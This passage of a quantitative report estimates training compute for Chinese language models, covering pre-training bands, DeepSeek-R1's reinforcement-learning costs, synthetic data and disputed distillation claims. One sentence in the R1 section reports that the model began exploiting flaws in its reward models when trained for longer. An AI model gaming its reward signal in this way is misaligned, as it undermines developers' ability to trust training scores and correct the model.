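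If DeepSeek did calculate the hours this way, any error in the token count carried over into the GPU-hours. The 39% MFU isn't independent evidence either, because calculating it requires the same count of FLOP per token. The agreement to within a tenth of a percent shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another and that outsiders have understood what each one covers, but it doesn't show that the token count is correct.

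Better evidence would have to come from someone other than the developer, such as a cloud provider with usage records or an auditor with access to the training logs. DeepSeek has made some independent checking possible by publishing important parts of its training software, including the code for FP8 matrix multiplication and for communication between experts. Anyone with enough H800s can measure how fast this code runs. Such tests could support the claimed number of tokens processed per day, but they can't confirm how many days the training took.

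DeepSeek's figures are still probably roughly right. The implied speed is close to what Meta and the Apertus developers achieved, and to misstate the figures by much, DeepSeek would have had to publish consistent false numbers in two papers months apart. Accepting the figures for LongCat-2.0 requires much more trust in Meituan, because a wide range of token counts would fit what it has disclosed about its hardware.

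### Epoch AI's confidence bands

Epoch AI gives an estimate one of three confidence labels, depending on how much of it rests on assumptions. An entry's label describes the least certain of its recorded values for compute, parameters and dataset size.

An estimate counts as "Confident" if the developer reported every input or if the only assumption is an ordinary one. An estimate that only assumes a language model's MFU usually qualifies, because MFU typically falls within a narrow range of 30% to 50%. Epoch AI's example of a "Likely" estimate is MedBERT, a medical language model that took one week to train on one V100. The developers didn't say which number format they used or whether they used the chip's matrix-multiplication units, and these unknowns could change the result by a factor of four.

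Applying these criteria to Chinese models gives the following bands. They are not labels taken from Epoch AI's database.

| Band | Models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, LongCat-2.0 | Active parameters and training tokens disclosed |
| Likely (factor of 10) | Kimi K3, ERNIE 4.5 | Active parameters known, training tokens not disclosed |
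| Speculative (factor of 31) | Qwen4-Max | Neither disclosed |

The range of plausible token counts for Kimi K3 is narrow enough for a "Confident" rating, but "Likely" is safer because the central estimate uses another company's token count.

LongCat-2.0 is in the top band because its 6ND estimate needs only two numbers, both disclosed. An estimate from hardware alone would have to assume the chips' peak speed, the training duration, the MFU and the time lost to failures, so it would belong in a lower band.

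Each band applies to a single model, so comparing bands makes the difference between models look less certain than it is. DeepSeek-V3's band of 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP includes the central estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But DeepSeek published both token counts, and both estimates use the same rule, so some errors would affect both in the same direction. If DeepSeek counts tokens consistently, V4-Pro's pre-training took roughly three times as much compute as V3's, even if both totals are somewhat off.

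## Reinforcement learning and the $294,000 reported for DeepSeek-R1

The estimates so far cover only pre-training. For DeepSeek-V3 this leaves out little, because post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours. In January 2025, a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base model, mainly through reinforcement learning. When *Nature* published a paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that this work cost $294,000, and news reports presented that as the cost of training the model.

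### How the model learns from its own answers

A rollout is one answer that a model writes during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version, using only reinforcement learning and no examples of good answers.

Each training step used 32 questions in mathematics, programming and logic, with 16 answers to each. Fixed rules determined the scores. For a mathematics problem, the software compared the final answer with the correct one, and for a programming problem it ran the code on test cases. It then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

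Advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. The software then changes the parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took just as much compute.

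DeepSeek also penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference model, an earlier copy of itself that was replaced every 400 steps. The whole method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

### Operations per generated token

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and processing it with the reference model takes another 2N. Training on it takes the usual 6N, which includes repeating the forward pass because generation doesn't keep the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. The total for R1-Zero is 10N, or 370 billion FLOP per token.

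| Operation | FLOP per token | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | 2N | Always |
| Running the reference model | 2N | If training penalises drift |
| Running a reward model of the same size | 2N | If rules can't score the answer |
| Training on the answer | 6N | If the developer uses the answer for training |
| Running and training a value model of the same size | 8N | In PPO, an older method |

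Rules can't score a poem or a piece of advice, so for general requests DeepSeek used reward models, which are networks trained to predict how good an answer is. The helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1. DeepSeek used these models only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, because with more steps R1 began to exploit flaws in the scoring.

The value model in the last row predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the 8N. In the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems with a small model. PPO did much worse with its usual settings and came close to GRPO after careful tuning, which takes more compute.

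None of these counts includes attention between tokens, which is a larger omission than in pre-training because V3's attention takes more arithmetic when the model generates text. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025), attention takes about as much arithmetic per new token as the parameters do once the preceding text reaches about 5,000 tokens.

For a run with rule-based scoring, the total is then:

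Reinforcement learning FLOP ≈ steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × 10N

The weights provide only N. The pre-training token count doesn't help with the rest, because the model generates the text for this stage itself. R1-Zero's run went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions. Even having the full set would help little, because the compute depends on how many answers the model wrote and how long they were.

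### Where the $294,000 comes from

The supplement breaks the cost into three items, at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, which is 101,376 GPU-hours. It then trained R1 on the same number of chips for about 80 hours, or 40,960 GPU-hours. (It also describes the second period as "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours, but the table uses 80.)

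CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* gives a common but incomplete account of the figure, reporting that DeepSeek trained R1 for a total of 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to only $82,000. The $294,000 covers all three items, while the 80 hours cover only the last. R1-Zero accounts for more than two-thirds of the money, and it belongs in the total because DeepSeek cleaned up some of its answers and used them to start R1's training.

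The $82,000 covers several stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand examples and applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned the base model on those, and finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning took a small part of the 41,000 GPU-hours. If the 800,000 examples averaged 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, two or three passes over them took 3 to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or between 2,000 and 3,500 GPU-hours at V3's pre-training speed.

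The largest cost missing from the $294,000 is pre-training the base model, V3, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at the same price per GPU-hour. With V3's long-context training and R1's own 147,000 GPU-hours included, training R1 from random parameters took 2.93 million GPU-hours and cost about $5.9 million.

The sum also excludes staff costs and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments, which used a 30-billion-parameter model and A100s, an older Nvidia chip. DeepSeek doesn't state how long the experiments took. The table has no entry for the six smaller models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's data.

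### From GPU-hours to FLOP

At the H800's BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 147,000 GPU-hours would be 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently than pre-training. An MFU of 5% to 20% gives 2.6 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 1% to 3% of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in V3's pre-training. Measured in GPU-hours, R1's share is 5.5%.

The formula gives a separate estimate for R1-Zero. The run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, so the model wrote 5.3 million answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the average answer length only in a chart. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 afterwards, when lengths jumped. Epoch AI read an average of around 4,000 tokens from an earlier version of the chart, which covered about 8,000 steps. If answers in the last 2,200 steps averaged 15,000 tokens, the average for the whole run was about 6,300.

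| Average answer length (tokens) | Tokens generated | FLOP at 10N per token | Implied MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 21 billion | 0.8 × 10²² | 2% |
| 8,000 | 43 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 4% |
| 16,000 | 85 billion | 3.2 × 10²² | 9% |

Including attention raises the compute in the middle row by a little more than a third, to 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, which gives an MFU of 6%. The true MFU was therefore probably near the bottom of the 5% to 20% range. If the rest of the work on R1 ran at a similar speed, the 147,000 GPU-hours amount to about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 1% of V3's pre-training compute.

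An estimate of V3's pre-training FLOP is therefore also a close estimate of R1's total training FLOP. Leaving out R1's reinforcement learning causes a smaller error than the 11% error from ignoring attention in pre-training.

### Why generating answers takes so much chip time

In pre-training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can read a parameter from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens. When a model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip can work on only one new token per answer at a time and has to read the parameters again for the next one.

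Generating many answers at once keeps the chip busier, but a mixture-of-experts model needs a very large number of them. An H800 can do roughly 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one 16-bit parameter, so each expert needs about 300 tokens at a time to keep the chip busy. R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers in each round, enough for 16 training steps. V3's routers send each token to one in every 32 experts, so even if a single copy of the model had handled all the answers, the average expert would have received only 256 tokens. DeepSeek divided the answers among several copies, so each expert received even fewer.

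The number of answers being generated at once also falls as the shorter ones finish. R1-Zero's run took 198 hours for 650 rounds, or about 18 minutes per round. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's public service generated R1's answers at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes about 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes about 22. A few very long answers could therefore have taken up much of a round while most of the chips' capacity was idle.

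To reduce the waste, DeepSeek used V3's multi-token prediction module to guess several tokens ahead, which shortened the wait for the longest answers, and checked finished answers while the chips were generating others. Its software still had to move models in and out of the chips' memory between generation, scoring and training.

Pre-training had an MFU of 35% by the same measure, which excludes attention. R1-Zero's MFU was about a tenth of that, so each FLOP took about ten times as much chip time. This is why R1's share of GPU-hours is several times its share of FLOP.

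### An estimate made before the disclosure

Epoch AI estimated the compute and cost of R1's reinforcement learning in January 2025, when DeepSeek had published neither GPU-hours nor the number of answers per step. Its estimate for R1-Zero was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and about $1 million.

| Input | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
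| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 | Chart only |
| Cost of R1-Zero | About $1 million | $202,000 |

Epoch AI took the numbers of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the biggest source of uncertainty. It suggested that the number of questions might be too high by a factor of 2. In fact, DeepSeek used 128 times fewer answers per step than Epoch AI had assumed. With the disclosed numbers and the same answer length, Epoch AI's own formula gives 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of its estimate. (The formula uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token. It allows for attention during generation but has no reference model and no second forward pass.)

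The cost estimate was much closer, at five times the reported cost of R1-Zero and 3.4 times the full $294,000. Epoch AI had assumed that the chips would work as efficiently as in pre-training. The real run used far fewer operations than estimated but needed far more chip time for each, so the two errors largely cancelled out. DeepSeek's figures imply an MFU of roughly 5%, which Epoch AI had considered unrealistically low for this stage.

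Epoch AI was right that reinforcement learning had cost much less than V3's pre-training and that there was no sign DeepSeek had understated its costs. But although Epoch AI was careful and had the weights, the paper and DeepSeek's earlier work, its FLOP estimate was wrong by a factor of 20 to 100, depending on the answer length and which operations one counts. Estimates for later models may be at least as far off, because their developers have disclosed even less.

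### MiniMax-M1 and DeepSeek-V3.2

One researcher told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025).

In June 2025, MiniMax reported that reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, which implies an hourly price per GPU close to the $2 that DeepSeek assumed. MiniMax used about 1.8 times as much chip time as DeepSeek did for R1. At an MFU of 5% to 20%, M1's reinforcement learning used between 4.6 × 10²² and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Like the R1 figure, the $534,700 excludes the cost of training the base model.

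For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported only that the computing budget for post-training exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training. If the percentage refers to GPU-hours, and pre-training means V3's original run, V3.2's post-training took more than 266,000 GPU-hours and cost more than $530,000. That minimum is about 1.8 times what DeepSeek reported for R1 and about what MiniMax spent.

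If DeepSeek was comparing FLOP, 10% of V3's pre-training would be 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take between 460,000 and 1.9 million GPU-hours at an MFU of 5% to 20%. The word "cost" fits chip time better, and a budget of exactly 10% of pre-training chip time would be only 1.4% to 6% of pre-training FLOP. Either way, 10% is a lower bound, and DeepSeek gave no upper bound.

The number of generated tokens is an easier way to judge such shares. Reinforcement learning takes about 10N per token and pre-training takes 6N, so N cancels out:

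Reinforcement learning FLOP / pre-training FLOP ≈ 1.7 × generated tokens / pre-training tokens

A model would have to generate and train on about 0.9 trillion tokens to use 10% of V3's pre-training FLOP. That is 20 times as many tokens as R1-Zero generated, assuming its answers averaged 8,000 tokens.

### DeepSeek-V4's merged specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company post-trained separate specialist models for V4 in areas such as mathematics, programming, instruction following and agent tasks (using tools over many steps). Each specialist was fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO. DeepSeek also trained different specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with their own length penalties and context limits.

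More than ten of these specialists then served as teachers for one final model. In this stage, called on-policy distillation, the final model writes an answer and a teacher computes the probability it would give each possible next token. Training moves the final model's probabilities towards the teacher's. If one teacher scores each answer, the stage takes 2N for generation, 2N for the teacher and 6N for training, the same 10N as R1-Zero. If ten teachers scored every answer, it would take 28N. DeepSeek sorts the training examples by teacher, which suggests one teacher per example.

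The released weights contain only the final model. Producing it required training the specialists, so an estimate of the final training run should include that compute, but an outsider can't tell from the weights that the specialists existed.

Scoring the answers also takes compute. For tasks that rules can't check, V4's specialists score answers by generating written evaluations, and DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to improve this scoring. Counting only the tokens in the answers would miss those in the evaluations.

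DeepSeek's account of specialist training and distillation includes no token counts, training steps or GPU-hours. DeepSeek says its GRPO settings are close to those in its earlier work, but they don't determine how long training lasted. If ten specialists each used 43 billion tokens for reinforcement learning, the middle figure for R1-Zero, this would have added about 2% to V4-Pro's pre-training FLOP. Reaching 10% would take 2 trillion tokens in total. Nothing DeepSeek has published rules out either amount.

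V3.2's figure of more than 10% is the best available clue, because V4's pipeline largely follows V3.2's, with distillation replacing the last reinforcement learning stage. But V4-Pro's pre-training took three times as much compute as V3's, so the share could have fallen even if DeepSeek used more compute for post-training.

### Kimi K3's teachers and sandboxes

Moonshot used a similar method for Kimi K3. It reports using reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an analysis of the technical report, this produced nine complete teacher models, one for each combination of the three areas and three effort levels. Moonshot then merged them into one model through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher for the relevant area and effort level checked each answer.

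Multiplying one teacher's compute by nine could overstate the total, because teachers in the same area may share much of their training. Moonshot started each run with a generous limit on answer length and then lowered it to produce the lower-effort models.

Moonshot also disclosed that it created 51,219,741 sandboxes, isolated virtual machines where the model can run commands without affecting other systems. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives the same total in rounded form. The total shows that Moonshot ran agent tasks on a very large scale, but it isn't a count of rollouts. It includes sandboxes for evaluating the model, and Moonshot could copy a finished sandbox so that scoring didn't alter the original. Answers that required no commands may not have needed a sandbox.

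The compute estimate also depends on the length of the rollouts, which is unknown. Suppose each sandbox corresponds to one rollout. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, the 10N rule gives 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2% of K3's estimated pre-training compute of 2.2 × 10²⁵. At 100,000 tokens, it gives 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 24%. Both lengths are plausible for a model that can work with a million tokens of context. The 10N rule is only a rough guide for agent tasks, because many of the tokens are tool output that the model reads instead of generating.

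The hardware information doesn't help either. Moonshot reports that it could keep an experiment with a context of one million tokens within a few hundred GPUs, but without a duration, that number doesn't limit the total. R1's MFU also may not apply, because Moonshot's software pauses unfinished rollouts once enough others are complete and resumes them in the next round. This avoids much of the waiting that probably slowed R1-Zero.

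Reinforcement learning involves more models and longer tasks than it did for R1, but its share of training FLOP needn't have risen as fast. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes Moonshot's view that developers of open models had neglected pre-training while expanding reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models. K3's pre-training took perhaps seven times as much compute as V3's, so post-training would have had to grow by the same factor to keep its share.

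### An improved model with the same 6ND estimate

The 6ND rule leaves out post-training compute, and DeepSeek's July 2026 update to V4-Flash is the clearest example. If the update's gains came from additional post-training, as Cunningham believes, N and D are unchanged, and the rule gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for both versions.

An analyst could try to set an upper limit on the update's compute from the roughly 14 weeks between the April preview and the update. If DeepSeek had used 10,000 H800s for the whole period at an MFU of 10%, it would have performed 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the compute of V4-Flash's pre-training. The real amount was probably far smaller, but an analyst can't establish that from the dates alone. At the other extreme, the update might have taken less than 1% of pre-training compute, as R1-Zero probably did.

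A large improvement can come from little compute, so the size of V4-Flash's gain isn't enough to estimate the compute behind its update. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during a run that added less than 1% to V3's pre-training FLOP on the middle estimate above. The updated V4-Flash could also have learned from a stronger teacher. To estimate the update's compute, outsiders would need DeepSeek to disclose the chip time or the number and length of the rollouts.

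## Synthetic data and training on other models' outputs

A stronger teacher can improve a student model with little additional training compute, because the teacher has already done much of the computation. This also happens in pre-training when developers add synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. The 6ND rule counts 6 FLOP per active parameter for each training token, whether a person or a model wrote it, so it leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic tokens.

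Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter of the writer, ignoring attention between tokens. Developers often generate more text than they need and discard the worst of it, so the total depends on everything the writer produced:

Generation FLOP ≈ 2 × M × S / k

Here M is the number of active parameters in the writer model, S is the number of synthetic tokens in the dataset, and k is the share of the output that the developer keeps. If the student trains on the same text three times, D includes it three times, but the writer generated it only once.

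If the model that generates the text and the model trained on it have the same number of active parameters, and the developer keeps all the output, generating the text takes a third as much compute as training on it once. If the developer keeps only one output in ten, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training once on the text that is kept.

The formula assumes short prompts. A model that rephrases a document also has to process the original, which takes another 2M per token, so a rephrasing about as long as the original takes roughly 4M per generated token. If another model then checks the result, the compute it uses to process the text adds to the total.

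### What Moonshot and Alibaba disclose

Moonshot rephrased its best texts to get more use out of them in training Kimi K2. A language model rewrote factual documents in different styles and from different perspectives, one chunk at a time, and software then checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Moonshot also rewrote mathematical documents as study notes and translated others into English.

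*Kimi K2* describes a test of this method on an early version of the model, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes over the text | Score on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.9% |

If the rephrasings were about as long as the originals, the student processed the same number of tokens in all three rows, so the 6ND rule gives the same estimate for each. But the last row used ten times as much generated text as the second, and the first row used none.

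Moonshot made at most two rephrased versions of each of its other large collections of factual text. It doesn't report how many of K2's 15.5 trillion tokens were synthetic or how large the rewriting model was. Rephrasing 1 trillion tokens with a model that has 32 billion active parameters, like K2, would take about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of K2's pre-training compute.

Moonshot's synthetic agent tasks were more elaborate but probably took far less compute. The company collected more than 3,000 real software tools and used models to generate over 20,000 more. Other models simulated the users and the tools' responses and carried out the tasks, and a judge model discarded the failures. This produced tens of thousands of training examples. Even if Moonshot kept 100,000 examples of 20,000 tokens each and discarded nine for every one it kept, generating them with a model as large as K2 would take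 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.04% of K2's pre-training compute. The simulators and the judge are unlikely to have raised the total above 1%.

Alibaba used synthetic text on a much larger scale. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says the earlier models Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder generated "trillions of text tokens" for Qwen3's pre-training, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Alibaba doesn't state which model sizes it used. If "trillions" means 2 trillion to 10 trillion, and the models had 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, generating the text took 2.8 × 10²² to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding discarded text. That is 0.6% to 30% of the pre-training compute of Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in the family.

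Trillions of further tokens came from PDF files. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can process images, extracted the text, and Qwen2.5 then cleaned it up. People wrote most of these documents, so the text arguably isn't synthetic, but extracting it still took compute. One model wrote each token and the other read and rewrote it, which takes about 6M FLOP per token if both models have M parameters. With 72-billion-parameter models, 1 trillion tokens would take 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 9% of Qwen3-235B-A22B's pre-training compute, excluding the compute used to process the page images.

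### One trillion tokens from a 72-billion-parameter model

Suppose a dense model with 72 billion parameters, the size of the largest Qwen2.5 model, wrote 1 trillion of Qwen3-235B-A22B's training tokens and Alibaba kept them all:

2 × 72 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Generating the synthetic tokens takes compute equal to 3% of the 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the student's pre-training. The share is small because only one token in 36 is synthetic. Generating each synthetic token takes 144 billion FLOP, slightly more than the 132 billion needed to train on it, because the student has only 22 billion active parameters.

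The next table shows how the total changes if Alibaba discarded some of the text. The GPU-hours are for H800s assumed to run at 5% to 20% of their BF16 peak. Denain and Wu use this range for reinforcement learning because so much of that work is generation.

| Share of output kept | Tokens written | Generation FLOP | Relative to the student's pre-training | H800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ | 3% | 0.2 to 0.8 million |
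| Half | 2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 6% | 0.4 to 1.6 million |
| One in ten | 10 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 2.0 to 8.1 million |

At an MFU of 35%, the student's pre-training would take about 3.8 million H800 GPU-hours. If Alibaba kept every output, generation would have used 3% as many FLOP as pre-training but 5% to 21% as much chip time. If it kept one output in ten, generation could have taken between half and twice as much chip time as pre-training.

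Generation takes this long because the chips keep rereading the parameters from memory, as in R1's reinforcement learning. Bulk generation should still be more efficient than R1-Zero's run, because the chips can work on thousands of documents at once and start a new one whenever another finishes. A dense model also needs far fewer documents at a time than a mixture-of-experts model to keep its chips busy. The true figures are therefore probably nearer the lower end of each GPU-hour range.

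### Text from American models

A company can also train on the outputs of a competitor's model, which are generated on the competitor's chips. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders can't examine the IP addresses and request metadata it used to link the accounts to them.

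Anthropic published neither the number of tokens nor the size of its models, so only a rough estimate is possible. The next table gives one for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, counting 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token in the prompts and answers.

| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total tokens | FLOP if Claude has 100 billion active parameters | FLOP if it has 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
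| 1,000 | 13 billion | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²² |
| 10,000 | 130 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| 50,000 | 650 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

The values range from less than 0.1% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute to about 40%. The bottom row is unlikely. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese developers took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests". Read literally, this suggests thousands of tokens per exchange, not tens of thousands, which would put most of the plausible values below 10% of V3's pre-training compute.

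If each exchange has 10,000 tokens and the model that writes it has 100 billion active parameters, generating Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would take 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would take 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

These small amounts of compute could still have had a large effect. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in the main fine-tuning stage for R1, so 13 million exchanges would be a very large post-training dataset. Some of the alleged use would not appear in the student's token count. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning. The student would then learn from the scores without training on anything Claude wrote.

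The US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

The release dates don't support much of the case against DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million cost. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek used for V3 and R1, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. DeepSeek could have used those two only for later updates, which the $5.6 million doesn't cover. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available before V3. If DeepSeek bought 10 billion tokens from them at an assumed $10 per million, it paid $100,000, or about 2%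 of the reported cost. Producing data of the same quality without those models could have cost far more, but the agencies give no figure for their claim.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies around the world use and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and cooperation and said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Neither response contains numbers that would narrow the compute estimate.

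The evidence about Kimi K3 is also disputed. The US agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. In July, before the advisory, researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence for such claims (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By late November, Moonshot had reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, citing Reuters).

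### An American model with a Chinese teacher

At least one US developer, Thinking Machines, has openly trained on a Chinese model's outputs. It began the post-training of its open-weight model Inkling by fine-tuning on synthetic data from several open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. It reports that this stage used a small fraction of compute and that most went into reinforcement learning.

This case is easier to estimate than MiniMax's because the teacher's size is public. K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so generating 1 million examples of 10,000 tokens each would take 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and Thinking Machines pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Generating the examples would therefore add less than 0.01% to Inkling's pre-training compute, and even a hundred times as much text would add only 0.6%.

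Training K2.5 itself took about 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including this would increase Inkling's total by more than half, so the decision whether to include it affects the estimate far more than the unknown number of examples does.

### Whether to count the teacher's compute

One argument for including the teacher's compute is that a model's total should cover all the computation that contributed to its abilities. Whether to accept this depends on what the total is for. An analyst estimating how many chips MiniMax needed should leave out computation that ran on Anthropic's chips, but one comparing how much computation two models required should include it, because the teacher's text is equally useful whoever owns the chips.

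The argument also assumes that the generated text contributed to the student's abilities. Moonshot's SimpleQA test supports this for text the student trained on, since the model learned more from rephrased documents than from repeated ones. It is harder to judge whether discarded text contributed. An industry submission to the EU, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, objects to counting the compute used for generation, partly because the final training data rarely includes a whole synthetic dataset. It also argues that isolating the compute used to generate the included part is technically infeasible.

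The first objection is weak when a developer generates ten answers to keep the best one, because finding it required generating the other nine. Dividing by k includes the compute used for them. If a developer abandons an entire dataset, the compute should be counted with its failed experiments. The practical objection is stronger, especially for outsiders, who rarely know k. A developer could still calculate the compute by logging how many tokens each job generates and multiplying by 2M.

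If these premises hold, the student's total should include the compute used to generate the synthetic text it trained on. Including the teacher's training as well requires a further premise, that whatever was necessary for the text also counts. Claude's training was necessary for the text MiniMax used, but Anthropic would have trained Claude anyway, so MiniMax's model caused only the generation. The total should also include the teacher's training when a developer trains the teacher specifically for the student, as DeepSeek did with V4's specialists.

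*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses for a project, including the compute for teacher models it trains and queries it buys. The paper warns of a "distillation loophole", in which a company uses a lot of compute to train a teacher but reports only the smaller amount used to train the student. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly on R1's outputs but whose reported cost excludes R1's training.

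In this case the loophole is small, because R1's 147,000 GPU-hours would add only 5% to V3's 2.788 million. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, so a total that also included the pre-training behind R1 would count V3's pre-training twice.

One compromise assigns each student a share of the teacher's training compute, in proportion to how much of the teacher's output it used. If a teacher generates 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime and a student trains on 1 trillion of them, the student is assigned 1% of the teacher's training compute. But the lifetime output is unknown until the teacher is retired, and companies rarely publish it. The student's total would also keep falling as other customers used the teacher.

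### A public dataset and a hundred models

Suppose someone publishes the trillion-token dataset from the earlier example and a hundred developers each use it to train a model. The teacher has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (about half as many as Qwen3), so its training took 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each student's pre-training takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

| What each student's total includes | Added to each student | Sum over 100 students |
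|---|---|---|
| None of the teacher's compute | 0 | 0 |
| All the generation | 1.4 × 10²³ (4%) | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| A hundredth of the generation | 1.4 × 10²¹ (0.04%) | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| All the generation and all the teacher's training | 7.9 × 10²⁴ (240%) | 7.9 × 10²⁶ |
| A hundredth of both | 7.9 × 10²² (2.4%) | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |

Adding the teacher's full training compute to every student's total gives an absurd result. Each total more than triples, and the hundred totals together count a single training run of 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a hundred times, as 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

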